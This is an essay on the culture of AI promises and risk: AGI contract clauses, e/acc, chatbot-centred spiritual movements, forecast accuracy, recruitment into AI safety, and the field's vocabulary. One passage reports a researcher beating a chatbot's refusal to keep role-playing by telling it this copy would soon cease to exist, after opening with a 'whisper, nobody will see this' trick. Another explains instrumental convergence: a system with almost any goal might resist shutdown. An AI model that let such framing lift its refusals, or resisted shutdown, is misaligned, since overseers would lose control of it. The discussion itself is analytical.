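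The prospect of AGI shaped OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest early backer. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, Microsoft would lose some of its rights to the company's technology, as Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) explains. Billions of dollars depended on that declaration, although AGI had no agreed definition. In October 2025 the companies agreed that Microsoft would keep its rights until 2032 and that an independent panel would check any declaration. In April 2026 they dropped both the clause and the panel. Microsoft's licence now runs to 2032 however far the technology advances, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*.

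OpenAI still uses the term "AGI" in public. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported that the company announced the beginning of the "AGI era" when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Three days later, TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* reported that an OpenAI executive thought the company was 80% of the way to AGI and expected an internal AGI system before the end of the year. Announcing an AGI era before AGI exists makes sense only if the term is very loose, and since April no contract has required anyone to define it more precisely.

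Other companies make similar promises. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Both writers say they are not prophets but still prophesy. They present AGI as the next stage of history, admit its risks within a hopeful story, and imply that firms like theirs are indispensable without mentioning that those firms sell anything. Barkett infers that this rhetoric comes at least partly from the two firms' position, since competitors would normally try to sound different. Two essays are weak evidence for that, because Barkett chose them from the same genre, and almost any executive's essay on the future of civilisation would be grand and hopeful. Barkett makes no claim about whether the essays persuaded readers.

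Foundation Capital, a venture capital firm, describes the same dynamic approvingly as a self-reinforcing "flywheel" of narrative, capability and capital. Hanna argues in *The Myth of AGI* that promises of AGI also helped to motivate Stargate, a huge American data-centre project, and a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed in 2025. The Senate then removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, so these promises influenced legislators less than the House vote suggested.

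Followers can push a company's promise further than the company wants. In early January 2025 Altman helped to raise expectations by writing that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. A rumour soon spread on X that OpenAI had already built it in secret. On January 20 Altman complained that "Twitter hype is out of control again" and asked people to lower their expectations, adding that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month (Fortune, 2025).

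### From transhumanists to effective accelerationists

Many people who organise around AI's promise own no shares in AI companies. Transhumanists think people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing. By the 1990s they were meeting on email lists and in small associations, one of which Nick Bostrom co-founded in 1998. Singularitarians expect a "Singularity", a point at which machines more intelligent than people improve so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge popularised the idea in a 1993 essay, in which he predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later predicted that the Singularity would occur in 2045.

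Yudkowsky's institute began among these people, and its original aim of building a superintelligence quickly was a singularitarian one. This shared origin is one reason some critics treat the AI-risk community and the enthusiasts as a single ideology, under the acronym TESCREAL.

Accelerationism also has roots in British philosophy. Nick Land and Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit at the University of Warwick, where from about 1993 to 2003 a small group mixed theory with science fiction and the occult. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) traces the group's idea of "hyperstition" into present-day AI circles. A hyperstition is a story that makes itself true by changing what people do. Land thought capitalism was especially open to hyperstition because confidence in an economy helps it grow. Sociologists study a very similar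 effect, which they call a performative expectation, while some accelerationists try to produce it.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, appeared on X in 2022. Its best-known founder posted as "Beff Jezos". In December 2023, Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and was starting a computing company. The movement's early texts argue from thermodynamics that the universe favours structures that capture energy and use it to grow, that civilisation and AI continue this process, and that people should help it along. The last claim doesn't follow from the others, because physics might favour growth, as it favours the spread of a successful virus, without giving anyone a reason to help.

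The investor Marc Andreessen made a more practical case in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023. He argued that AI will save lives, so slowing it down will cause deaths it could have prevented, and he called such deaths a form of murder. He also listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the ideas his side opposes. Belsunces Gonçalves reads the manifesto as cyberlibertarian, meaning that it treats digital technology as a source of freedom and democratic government as an obstacle. Andreessen's firm invests in AI and would gain from lighter regulation. His argument still needs an answer, because delaying a real cure does harm people. Whether delay would harm more people than haste depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which is what he and the AI-risk community disagree about.

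People could join e/acc just by adding the tag to their username, so the number of tags is a poor measure of how many accepted the philosophy. Open-source communities require more involvement because members build things together. Nous Research, which calls itself "The AI Accelerator Company", develops language models with volunteers and other open-source developers. Some people in such communities want AGI soon, while others mainly want to stop a few large companies from controlling the technology, an aim that doesn't depend on any belief about AGI.

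Karan Malhotra, one of Nous's founders, created a prompt called World Sim, which makes a chatbot act as a computer that can simulate whole worlds. Users posted the strangest results on X and borrowed one another's prompts. Holly Elmore of Pause AI US publicly asked what a prominent experimenter known as Janus was doing with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Some people replied that it was exploration, and others that it was entertainment or a bid for attention. Elmore and Janus ended up on good terms, although she did not adopt his outlook.

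### Groups that treat AI as a spiritual being

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, founded a church called Way of the Future in 2015. Its stated purpose was to worship a "Godhead" based on AI. Levandowski expected machines to become more intelligent than people and eventually take charge, and he wanted the handover to be peaceful. The church attracted worldwide press coverage but held no regular services. He closed it at the end of 2020 and gave its funds, about $175,000, to a civil rights charity. In 2023 he announced a revival and told Bloomberg that a couple of thousand people were taking part, a figure that comes only from him.

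Levandowski's church worshipped a machine that nobody had built, but once chatbots could hold long conversations, people could have religious experiences with an existing one. Shanahan, a computer scientist, and Singler, who studies religion, examined how such exchanges work. In March 2024 Shanahan held two conversations with Claude 3 Opus. The first, mainly about consciousness, ran to 43,000 words and opened with a trick from LessWrong, in which the user pretends to whisper and tells the model that nobody will see a whispered reply. In the second, which ran to 14,000 words and used prompts inspired by World Sim, Claude played the command line of an all-powerful computer and then, at Shanahan's request, Maitreya, the future Buddha.

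The researchers looked for the sources of the output without judging whether any of it was true. They found Buddhist, Hindu and Gnostic ideas, New Age vocabulary, *The Matrix* and writings on the Singularity, but no terms specific to Islam. Some of the chants were misquotations. Much of what seemed original recombined phrases that people had used for decades.

Shanahan had also steered the conversations throughout. The model wrote in whispers only when he did, and he introduced every imaginary object, including a cup of tea that the model kept describing itself sipping. When it refused to continue because the role play might be psychologically dangerous, he overcame this by arguing that this copy of Claude would cease to exist when the conversation ended. A user who receives a revelation from a chatbot may therefore be reading an elaborate version of their own suggestions.

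Two conversations in which one expert deliberately steered a model towards mysticism show what it can produce, but not how often ordinary users get such replies or what those users come to believe. Shanahan and Singler nevertheless predicted that religious and political movements centred on AI would keep growing. They noted that nineteenth-century Spiritualists needed a medium to reach the spirits, whereas anyone with access to a chatbot can consult it directly.

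In spring 2025, ChatGPT users, many of them using the GPT-4o model, began to post strikingly similar messages about spirals, recursion and AI personas they had "awakened". Observers call the pattern Spiralism. Adele Lopez published an early account on LessWrong that September, and Rolling Stone later reported on the pattern. Users shared prompts meant to produce the same persona in other people's chatbots and gathered on Reddit and Discord. They had no founder or agreed creed. The same model gives similar answers to similar questions, and some users took the resemblance as proof that they had all found a real being. Accounts of Spiralism draw largely on public posts, which overrepresent the most devoted users and don't always show whether the writer was sincere or playing.

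A group can also form around a chatbot's prophecy without much faith in it. Andy Ayrey created an AI agent called Terminal of Truths and trained it on material from conversations between copies of Claude. In 2024 the agent posted on X about a coming deity, which it named after an obscene internet joke. An anonymous user created a cryptocurrency named after the deity, and its total market value passed $500 million in little more than a week. People had a reason to buy it if they expected others to buy, whether or not they believed the prophecy.

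### Doom as advertising

Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, asks why pessimistic stories about AI have done so well. Part of the answer is the charge, described by Bristow and colleagues, that frightening warnings can serve as publicity for AI companies. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, extends the charge to people outside the companies. He accepts that most of those who warned of imminent AGI meant well and wanted to slow AI down, but he argues that they gave its makers free publicity and helped convince the White House that language models were vital to national survival.

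Marcus's main example is a dispute at the Pentagon. Amodei refused to let the military use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for drones without human control, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned to OpenAI. Marcus suggests that years of talk about world-changing AI had made Hegseth more eager for it, but he offers no evidence for this, and Hegseth might have wanted it for ordinary military reasons. Diehl goes further in *AGI Discourse as Kayfabe* and calls industry leaders insincere. Kayfabe is a wrestling term for presenting staged fights as real.

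The history of the warnings counts against the idea that they began as marketing. Norbert Wiener published his in 1960. Yudkowsky's paper on AI as a global risk came out in 2008, two years before DeepMind was founded, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded. None of these authors had an AI product to sell, although Yudkowsky's institute depended on donors who shared his fears. Some people who gave later warnings risked losing money. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition, and he kept the shares.

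This answers Diehl better than it answers Marcus, whose complaint is about effects. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Sincere warnings about AI can therefore lead people to build it. It is harder to say whether the warnings sped AI up overall, because they also led to safety institutes and campaigns for a pause, and investors might have arrived anyway once ChatGPT had millions of users.

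Warnings from executives deserve more suspicion because they have a product to sell. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each step up. The proposal advertises OpenAI, since it implies that such systems are within reach. It could also reduce the company's sales if the limits delayed a release. A reasonable test of the proposal is whether OpenAI accepts a limit on a system it is ready to sell.

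### Whether "hype" is the right word

*Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reported that leaders of AI companies were predicting in March 2025 that machines would soon overtake people, and that many researchers dismissed this as marketing spin. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) offers a partial check by comparing several groups' forecasts with what happened over the following year and a half. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, and the general public were among those who underestimated AI most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious.

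| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured in human working time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
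| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Company leaders' predictions were only slightly too optimistic. Todd calculates that a reader would have done well to assume that what leaders predicted for the next six months would take six to eighteen. Progress has run at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers thought extreme.

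Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours and chose which forecasts to score, so he is not a neutral judge. But he reports his own misses, including a forecast of a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open mathematics problem by the end of 2027, and a forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the end of 2026, which may prove too high.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a different impression because it selects the most prominent public predictions. Of the five it had settled by August 2026, only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five famous predictions are a small and unrepresentative sample, and the ledger counts a prediction that comes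 true a few months late as a miss. Still, its results fit Todd's finding that executives tend to set dates too early.

The executives' fairly good forecasting record is weaker evidence of foresight than the same record would be from an outsider, because executives see unreleased models and decide how much their companies spend on the next ones. Their forecasts also attract the money that makes faster progress possible, as the sociology of expectations would predict.

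Forecasts of AI's effects on society have been less accurate than forecasts of its capabilities. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement were right, but asks where the economic growth and job losses are. Todd found no large effect on employment or GDP by October 2026, which is what he and most other forecasters had expected.

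Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, made the best-known error of this kind when he predicted in 2016 that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. In a 2026 interview that Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes, he said he was wrong because cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, and because he had based his picture of the job on a former student who only read scans and never spoke to patients. By his estimate, American regulators have now approved about a hundred AI systems that interpret scans, so he was more accurate about the technology than about how it would affect hospitals. Townhall, an opinion site, concludes that politicians should hold back from regulating AI, but an error about radiologists' jobs does not show that other dangers are small.

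"Hype" suits some claims about AI much better than others. It fits "AI washing", the practice of selling ordinary software as AI. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* found this practice alongside inflated company valuations and real breakthroughs. "Hype" also fits confident deadlines that executives repeatedly miss. It is mostly the wrong word for forecasts about AI's abilities since early 2025, because those forecasts were usually too low. Belsunces Gonçalves uses "deep hype" for promises set so far in the future that nobody can check them. The term fits a prediction of a transformed civilisation, but not a predicted score on a mathematics test.

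## How people join and how commitment grows

Most people join the AI-risk community in stages. A recruit may hear about AI risk from a friend or a podcast, read about it for some months, join a student group or take an online course, go to a conference, win a paid fellowship and then get a job in the field. Some turn to protest instead, and many stop along the way. The best data on the early steps cover effective altruism, an important route into the community but not the only one.

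### First contact

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within effective altruism, runs the EA Survey, which 2,078 people took in 2024. The appeal for respondents, *Please Take the EA Survey 2024*, included a link for readers to share. Nobody has a full list of effective altruists to compare the respondents with. Rethink Priorities says in *Demographics* that many members do not take part and that response rates probably differ between groups.

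Personal contacts introduced 17.9% of respondents to effective altruism, 80,000 Hours introduced 15.8%, and a book, article or blog post introduced 12.7%. LessWrong was the largest source in 2014, at 39.1%, but its share has since fallen below 10%. A falling share does not necessarily mean fewer recruits. Sleegers and Moss found in *EA Survey 2022* that the share of respondents who first heard of effective altruism through GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had fallen, although the number had stayed about the same.

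How people reach the survey also affects its results. About 18.5% of respondents followed a link from 80,000 Hours. When the survey team left them out, the share who first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours fell from 15.8% to 11.5%. These figures imply that about 35% of the people who followed the link first heard of the movement through 80,000 Hours, three times the rate among other respondents. The 11.5% figure may be too low, because it excludes real members. The true share depends on how many effective altruists follow 80,000 Hours, which nobody knows.

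The team also sorted 1,196 written answers by whether the movement had tried to reach the person. It found active outreach, such as an advertisement, a student group or a talk, in 31.2% of cases. In another 24%, the person had found something effective altruists had made, for instance by searching online for an ethical career. The remaining 44.8% involved neither. The team put friends' recommendations in this last group, even when the friend was keen to recruit, so the outreach figures understate members' involvement.

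People discover effective altruism through different sources. Among survey respondents, about 25% of women first heard of it from a personal contact, compared with 15% of men. Men were about three times as likely as women to have found it through the blog Astral Codex Ten. Nearly 30% of respondents who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25, probably in part because organisers have concentrated on those campuses.

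The survey does not record where people first heard about AI risk, which for many came later. In earlier rounds, about 60% of longtermists said they had previously put another cause first. Newcomers can now start with AI. In *AI safety fieldbuilding*, 80,000 Hours says that its podcast, its videos and the scenario *AI 2027* are often people's first introduction to the subject, and in 2025 it made AI its main focus. This approach suits people who already care about AI, but may lose those who would have joined because of a cause such as malaria nets and changed their priorities later.

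### Friends and commitment

Survey respondents could also select several influences that had been important in getting them involved. Those who rated their own engagement in the top two of five levels gave different answers from the rest.

| Important for getting involved | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 62.1% | 55.8% |
| Personal contact with effective altruists | 60.9% | 26.5% |
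| A local or university group | 40.5% | 19.0% |
| A book | 36.1% | 18.3% |
| EA Global, the movement's main conference | 24.9% | 3.3% |
| GiveWell | 30.9% | 38.2% |

Personal contact was credited by 45% of respondents. Of these, 73% were highly engaged, compared with 38% of those who did not credit it. This implies that about 54% of respondents overall were highly engaged.

Sociologists who study religious conversion would expect this pattern. *Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965) describes a small group on the American West Coast, an early branch of Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church, that expected God to restore the world to the conditions of Eden by 1967. Lofland and Stark observed the group closely from early 1962 to mid-1963, by which time it had 21 converts, and obtained full information on 15 of them.

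They concluded that people converted only after several conditions had built up. Converts had felt lasting strain, saw problems in religious terms and had been searching for a faith. They then met the group at a turning point, such as a failed exam or a move to a new town, became attached to at least one member, and had no one close to them outside the group who could hold them back. People who met these conditions became "verbal converts", who sincerely professed the belief but did little for it. To become "total converts", who gave the group their time and money, they also needed daily contact with committed members.

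Friendship connected the first recruits. A missionary won over one housewife, then two of her neighbours, one neighbour's husband and his workmate. All five professed belief for many months, but they committed themselves fully only after the missionary moved into the married couple's home, close to the others. Recruits often grew fond of members while they still doubted the doctrine. Lofland and Stark wrote that "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". Ties to people outside the group discouraged conversion. One student gave up the group because his new wife could not accept it, although he still thought its message was probably true.

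Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, tested these claims on Nichiren Shoshu, an American Buddhist movement. Snow took part in it for a year and a half, and the pair analysed 504 testimonies from its newspaper. Of the 330 testimonies with enough detail, 82% came from people who had joined through friends or relatives. Only 22% came from people who had previously searched for a religion or looked to the supernatural for answers.

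Snow and Phillips also doubted that strain explained conversion. Ordinary Americans reported similar problems in national surveys, and converts tended to reinterpret their pasts. One man remembered thinking he was "pretty cool" before he joined, but through chanting he had come to believe that he had been "a total loser". *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?* (Greil and Rudy, 1984) reviewed ten case studies and again singled out bonds with members and intensive interaction. According to Breschel in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*, Lofland later said that he had meant the model only as an example of how to explain conversion to one movement.

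The importance of personal ties is the part of the model that has held up best and the part that fits the EA Survey. Friends also lead people into jobs, sports clubs and political parties, so this resemblance does not make effective altruism a religion.

The survey also does not show that personal contact causes commitment. People who work for effective altruist organisations meet many other members and may afterwards credit them for their commitment. Sociable people may be more likely both to make friends in the movement and to stay in it. Those who made friends there but later left are mostly missing from the survey, and those who stayed may remember their pasts differently, as the Buddhist converts did. Part of the gap for conferences comes from the question, which gives attending EA Global as an example of considerable engagement. Sleegers and Moss reply that in 2020 just over 45% of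 highly engaged respondents had never been to one.

How people first heard of effective altruism allows a cleaner comparison, because later commitment cannot change it. A personal contact had introduced 19.9% of highly engaged respondents and 15.6% of the others, a much smaller gap. Most of the larger gap therefore probably arises after people have heard of the movement, either because friends draw them further in or because involvement brings them friends.

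### Courses and conferences

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, began in 2021 as reading groups at Cambridge. Its founders wanted to work on AI safety but found no courses on it and few people to discuss it with. Its courses now take 25 to 40 hours, and by its own count it has more than 10,000 alumni.

BlueDot followed up with the 342 people who took its 2022 AI safety course. It judged that 18 of them were already working on AI safety when it accepted them, and that 123 were about two years later. Of the 105 who had entered the field since, 85 had said when they applied that they wanted to work in it. The other 20 had shown no such interest, and BlueDot believes most of them would not have entered the field without the course. By BlueDot's estimates, the course redirected at most 6% of its participants and may have sped up the careers of another 25%.

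BlueDot Impact's ratings of course applicants predict little about how they will do. In its *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, 14% of applicants rated "strong yes" produced a high-quality project, compared with 12% of the others, and 28% were highly engaged, compared with 30%. Course facilitators still recommended 11% of the "strong yes" group and only 5% of the rest. BlueDot noticed that people in the top group often seemed more excited about the course, so the raters and facilitators may both have been responding to enthusiasm.

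Later programmes tend to choose people who have been through earlier ones. ML4Good, which runs bootcamps for about 20 people at a time, looks for applicants who have taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course or a university group's events. Some people skip these steps. One person who later worked at 80,000 Hours went to an EA Global conference knowing almost nothing about effective altruism, because a friend who also studied philosophy had suggested it.

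### Fellowships

Fellowships pay people to do research for a few months under an experienced mentor, and they are much harder to get into. MATS, one of the best known, received about 2,200 applications for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers. A language model first screened out people who clearly fell below a minimum standard. For its experimental research track, MATS then based 50% of the score on research skills, 35% on technical ability and 15% on soft skills. Applicants whose experience was distant from the mentors' work lost 40% of their marks for research skills. The formula gave no marks for believing that AI is dangerous, but applicants also described their motivation, and mentors ranked the finalists themselves.

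MATS reported that 48% of the 63 scholars in its winter 2023–24 programme were working towards a degree. It says fellows in summer 2027 will get a $19,200 stipend, free housing and free food.

Few people go from one fellowship to another. Chris Clay looked up 647 alumni of nine fellowships and found that 12.4% had done another fellowship beforehand and 11.1% did another afterwards. Those with no earlier fellowship may still have taken a course or belonged to a student group.

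It is hard to tell how much fellowships change people's careers. In a 2024 survey, 78% of the MATS alumni who answered were working on making AI systems safe, either for an employer or independently. But only 72 people answered, 46% of those who could have. The true share could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the others worked in the field, to about 90%, if all of them did. MATS now puts the figure at 75% for everyone who took part before 2026.

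Even a complete count would not show how many alumni would have entered the field anyway. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), by an evaluation specialist, examined 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. In the MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that determined might well have entered the field by another route.

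The evaluator proposes comparing applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one. Programmes cannot judge talent precisely, so the two groups should be similar. A large difference in their later careers would suggest the fellowship caused it. Most programmes have already scored their applicants, and much career information is public. Individual programmes are usually too small to give a clear answer, so they would need to pool their data.

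Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme mainly tries to help talented people enter the field sooner and does not need to be the only reason they get there. He also argued that choosing fellows partly at random would waste time when AGI may be only a few years away. This is a serious objection to a randomised trial, but not to checking what happened to past applicants, which would not affect who gets a place.

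*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes surveys that the funder Coefficient Giving ran in 2020 and 2023. Coefficient asked a few hundred people who were working on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had influenced their careers. Such surveys can identify influences that successful recruits remember, but they leave out people who took the same courses and then went into other fields. Coefficient was also using the answers to judge its own grants.

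### Finding work

The field now trains people faster than it creates junior jobs. The evaluator quotes Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. That is about twice the number the 2025 count found working full-time on AI safety. Żurek thinks the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grant-makers, and few new fellowship graduates can fill those jobs.

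Most people take introductory courses with work in mind. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that the vast majority of participants in AGI Safety Fundamentals, an earlier BlueDot course, planned to look for a job, an internship or a fellowship next. Some had seen the courses as steps towards a research career but found that they could not get any further, and a few gave up on AI safety in frustration.

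At this stage, contacts and credentials matter as well as skills. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Experience from other fields can count for less. In a comment on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a public health worker with more than 20 years' experience wrote that several people had called former government employees too rigid for AI work.

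### Protest groups

Much less evidence exists about who joins protest groups, and most of it comes from press interviews and the groups' own accounts. PauseAI began in 2023, when Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started organising people online. Anyone can join its Discord server, and new volunteers can write to a politician before they attend a protest. PauseAI needs many members, so it has no reason to score applicants as a fellowship does. Some of its organisers nevertheless came through the same networks as the researchers. Holly Elmore, for example, was active in effective altruism before she led PauseAI US.

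Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco Bay Area, asks more of its members. They have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested several of them. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder, had already risked arrest in protests over abortion rights.

Research on other movements suggests why few people who fear AI go that far. In 1964, American students applied to spend the summer registering Black voters in Mississippi, where volunteers faced violence. The sociologist Doug McAdam later compared those who went with those who were accepted but withdrew. Lofland and Stark had no such comparison group. Both groups of students strongly supported the cause, but those who went had more experience of activism and knew more of the other volunteers. If AI protesters are similar, friendships and past activism will be better predictors of who blocks a door than people's estimates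 of the risk.

### Who leaves and why

Rethink Priorities surveyed effective altruists again in December 2023 and January 2024, about a year after the collapse of FTX. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, 39% said they had become less engaged over the past year. Average satisfaction had fallen from 6.99 soon after the collapse to 6.77. Respondents complained about weak leadership, a lack of diversity, how the community ranked causes, and too much emphasis on AI and existential risk.

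Satisfaction fell only slightly, and people who become less engaged have not necessarily left. But the survey probably understates departures, because people who have lost all interest in effective altruism have little reason to answer it. It is therefore better evidence about the complaints of people who stayed than about why others left.

Departures also make other results harder to interpret. Women make up a larger share of people who joined effective altruism recently than of those who joined long ago. The movement may be recruiting more women than it used to, or women may be more likely than men to leave after a few years. Surveys of current members cannot distinguish between these explanations.

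Safety researchers can also leave by moving to work that makes AI more capable. MATS identified three early alumni who described their work this way. Two helped train Anthropic's models, and the third worked with startups at an incubator for defensive technology. Clay estimated that about 4.5% of the fellows in his dataset worked at leading AI companies but not on their safety teams. A campaigner for a pause would count most of these people as having left, while someone who thinks careful companies should stay at the frontier might not.

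### Recruiting students

Critics and supporters disagree most about recruitment at universities. Half of the respondents to the 2024 EA Survey had got involved in effective altruism by age 24. But the average age of new members has risen from about 25 in the earliest cohorts to about 28 in recent ones. Undergraduates also fell from 17.7% of respondents in 2020 to 9.4% in 2024. University groups matter more for commitment than for first contact, since local and university groups together introduced only about 8% of respondents.

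Much of this looks like ordinary career recruitment. Banks, consultancies and armies also visit campuses, buy students dinner and pay interns. MATS says openly that it has aimed advertising at AI safety student groups. Its fellows choose to apply, know when the programme will end, and learn skills they can use elsewhere.

The case for calling recruitment a form of pressure rests on its message and setting. Unlike a bank, these recruiters tell students that human survival may depend on their choice of career, or that they have only a few years to help. A 20-year-old who believes this may find it hard to justify finishing a degree or choosing other work. Fellows who live, eat and work together also have the kind of daily contact that Lofland and Stark thought turned belief into full commitment. The recruiters also have plenty of money. A commenter on the 2022 survey counted at least $211 million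 in Open Philanthropy grants for longtermist community growth, including $2.6 million that 80,000 Hours spent on marketing in 2022.

Living with colleagues for twelve weeks is not coercive in itself, and MATS does not ask fellows to give up their families or savings. The risk of coercion grows when a young person's friends, housing and income all come from the community, because leaving could mean losing all three. Organisers can reduce this risk by encouraging students to keep other options open, presenting the best arguments against their own view, and being honest about the odds of finding work.

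Students get poor information about their odds of finding work in AI safety. BlueDot's website promises to help people build a career in the field "fast" and advertises that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. An evaluator found that BlueDot did not define an impactful role, say how many graduates the figure covered or explain how it counted them.

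## How shared vocabulary forms and what it does

People who take an AI safety course or do a summer fellowship learn the field's vocabulary along with its arguments. Many of the terms began with a few philosophers and forum users, and some have since spread to company announcements and newspapers. People use them to shorten an argument, show that they belong, direct attention to a problem or insult an opponent.

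### The history of six terms

The term *existential risk* comes from a 2002 paper by Nick Bostrom, and the philosopher Toby Ord brought the idea to general readers in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Both men use it to cover a permanent loss of humanity's prospects as well as extinction, so a world dictatorship that never ended could count even if everyone survived. Most outsiders take the phrase to mean only extinction. When the Center for AI Safety asked researchers and executives to sign a public statement in 2023, it used the word "extinction", which is clearer but leaves out catastrophes that humanity survives, such as permanent dictatorship.

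Mark Gubrud used *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, but few people noticed. Around 2002 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested it to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as a book title, to distinguish machines with broad abilities from programs that could only play chess or read handwriting. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which turned a research aim into a commercial milestone. Survey designers still write their own definitions. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked about systems that do better scientific research than the best human scientists. The organisers of a 2026 summit on existential risk asked about systems that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, and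 some attendees gave later dates because this definition included manual work.

In the early 2000s Yudkowsky wrote about "Friendly AI". *Alignment* replaced that phrase from about 2014, when Stuart Russell began to describe the task as aligning a machine's values with human ones and MIRI adopted the word. The new term sounded more like engineering, and computer scientists found it easier to use. By 2022 OpenAI was also using "alignment" for training a language model to follow instructions. Today a developer who calls a chatbot "well aligned" may mean only that it is helpful and polite, while a MIRI researcher may use "aligned" to mean that a superintelligence would be safe.

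*Infohazard* is short for "information hazard", Bostrom's term in a 2011 paper for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm. A standard example is the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. LessWrong users also came to apply the word to ideas that might distress people or speed up AI development. In the forum's best-known case, in 2010, Yudkowsky deleted a post arguing that a future AI might punish people who had imagined it but had not helped to build it. He then banned discussion of the idea for several years, which made it famous. In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default.

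*P(doom)* imitates the notation for a probability. The programmer Tim Tyler used it in LessWrong comments from 2009. In one he warned readers against consulting a "DOOM-mongering organisation" that wanted their money, so at least one early user was mocking the community. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes the term as an inside joke that spread to outsiders. Researchers were using it in earnest by 2021, and journalists took it up after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. In 2024 an Australian rock band named its record label p(doom) Records. But Singal still explained the term's meaning and pronunciation in *Will AI Kill You?*, written for readers of The Dispatch in autumn 2026.

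In the 2000s, people used *doomer* for those who expected oil shortages to bring down industrial civilisation, and in 2018 it became the name of an internet cartoon of a despairing young man. Accelerationists began applying it to the AI-risk community in about 2022. Because the word combines a forecast with a policy position, Rob Bensinger of MIRI has proposed separate labels for views on whether and when to build AGI, such as "AGI eventualist".

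### Four uses of a term

The term "instrumental convergence" condenses an argument. An agent with almost any goal will achieve more of that goal if it keeps running and gathers resources, so a system built only to schedule trains would have a reason to resist being switched off, even though nobody had given it the goal of surviving. Researchers who know the term can skip these steps and discuss whether real systems behave this way. They can also forget that the argument has premises, including that the system pursues one goal consistently and plans far ahead.

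Other terms show who belongs. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a LessWrong post of January 2024, Isaac King calls p(doom) a "shibboleth", a word that separates insiders from outsiders, and complains that some people give a high number to signal loyalty. *In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends using the number to sort people. It suggests asking employees of leading AI companies for their p(doom) and treating an answer below 1% as a sign that they probably don't know the arguments or are "maybe dumb in some ways". This test confuses knowledge with agreement, because someone who has read the whole literature and found it unconvincing gets the same result as someone who has read none of it.

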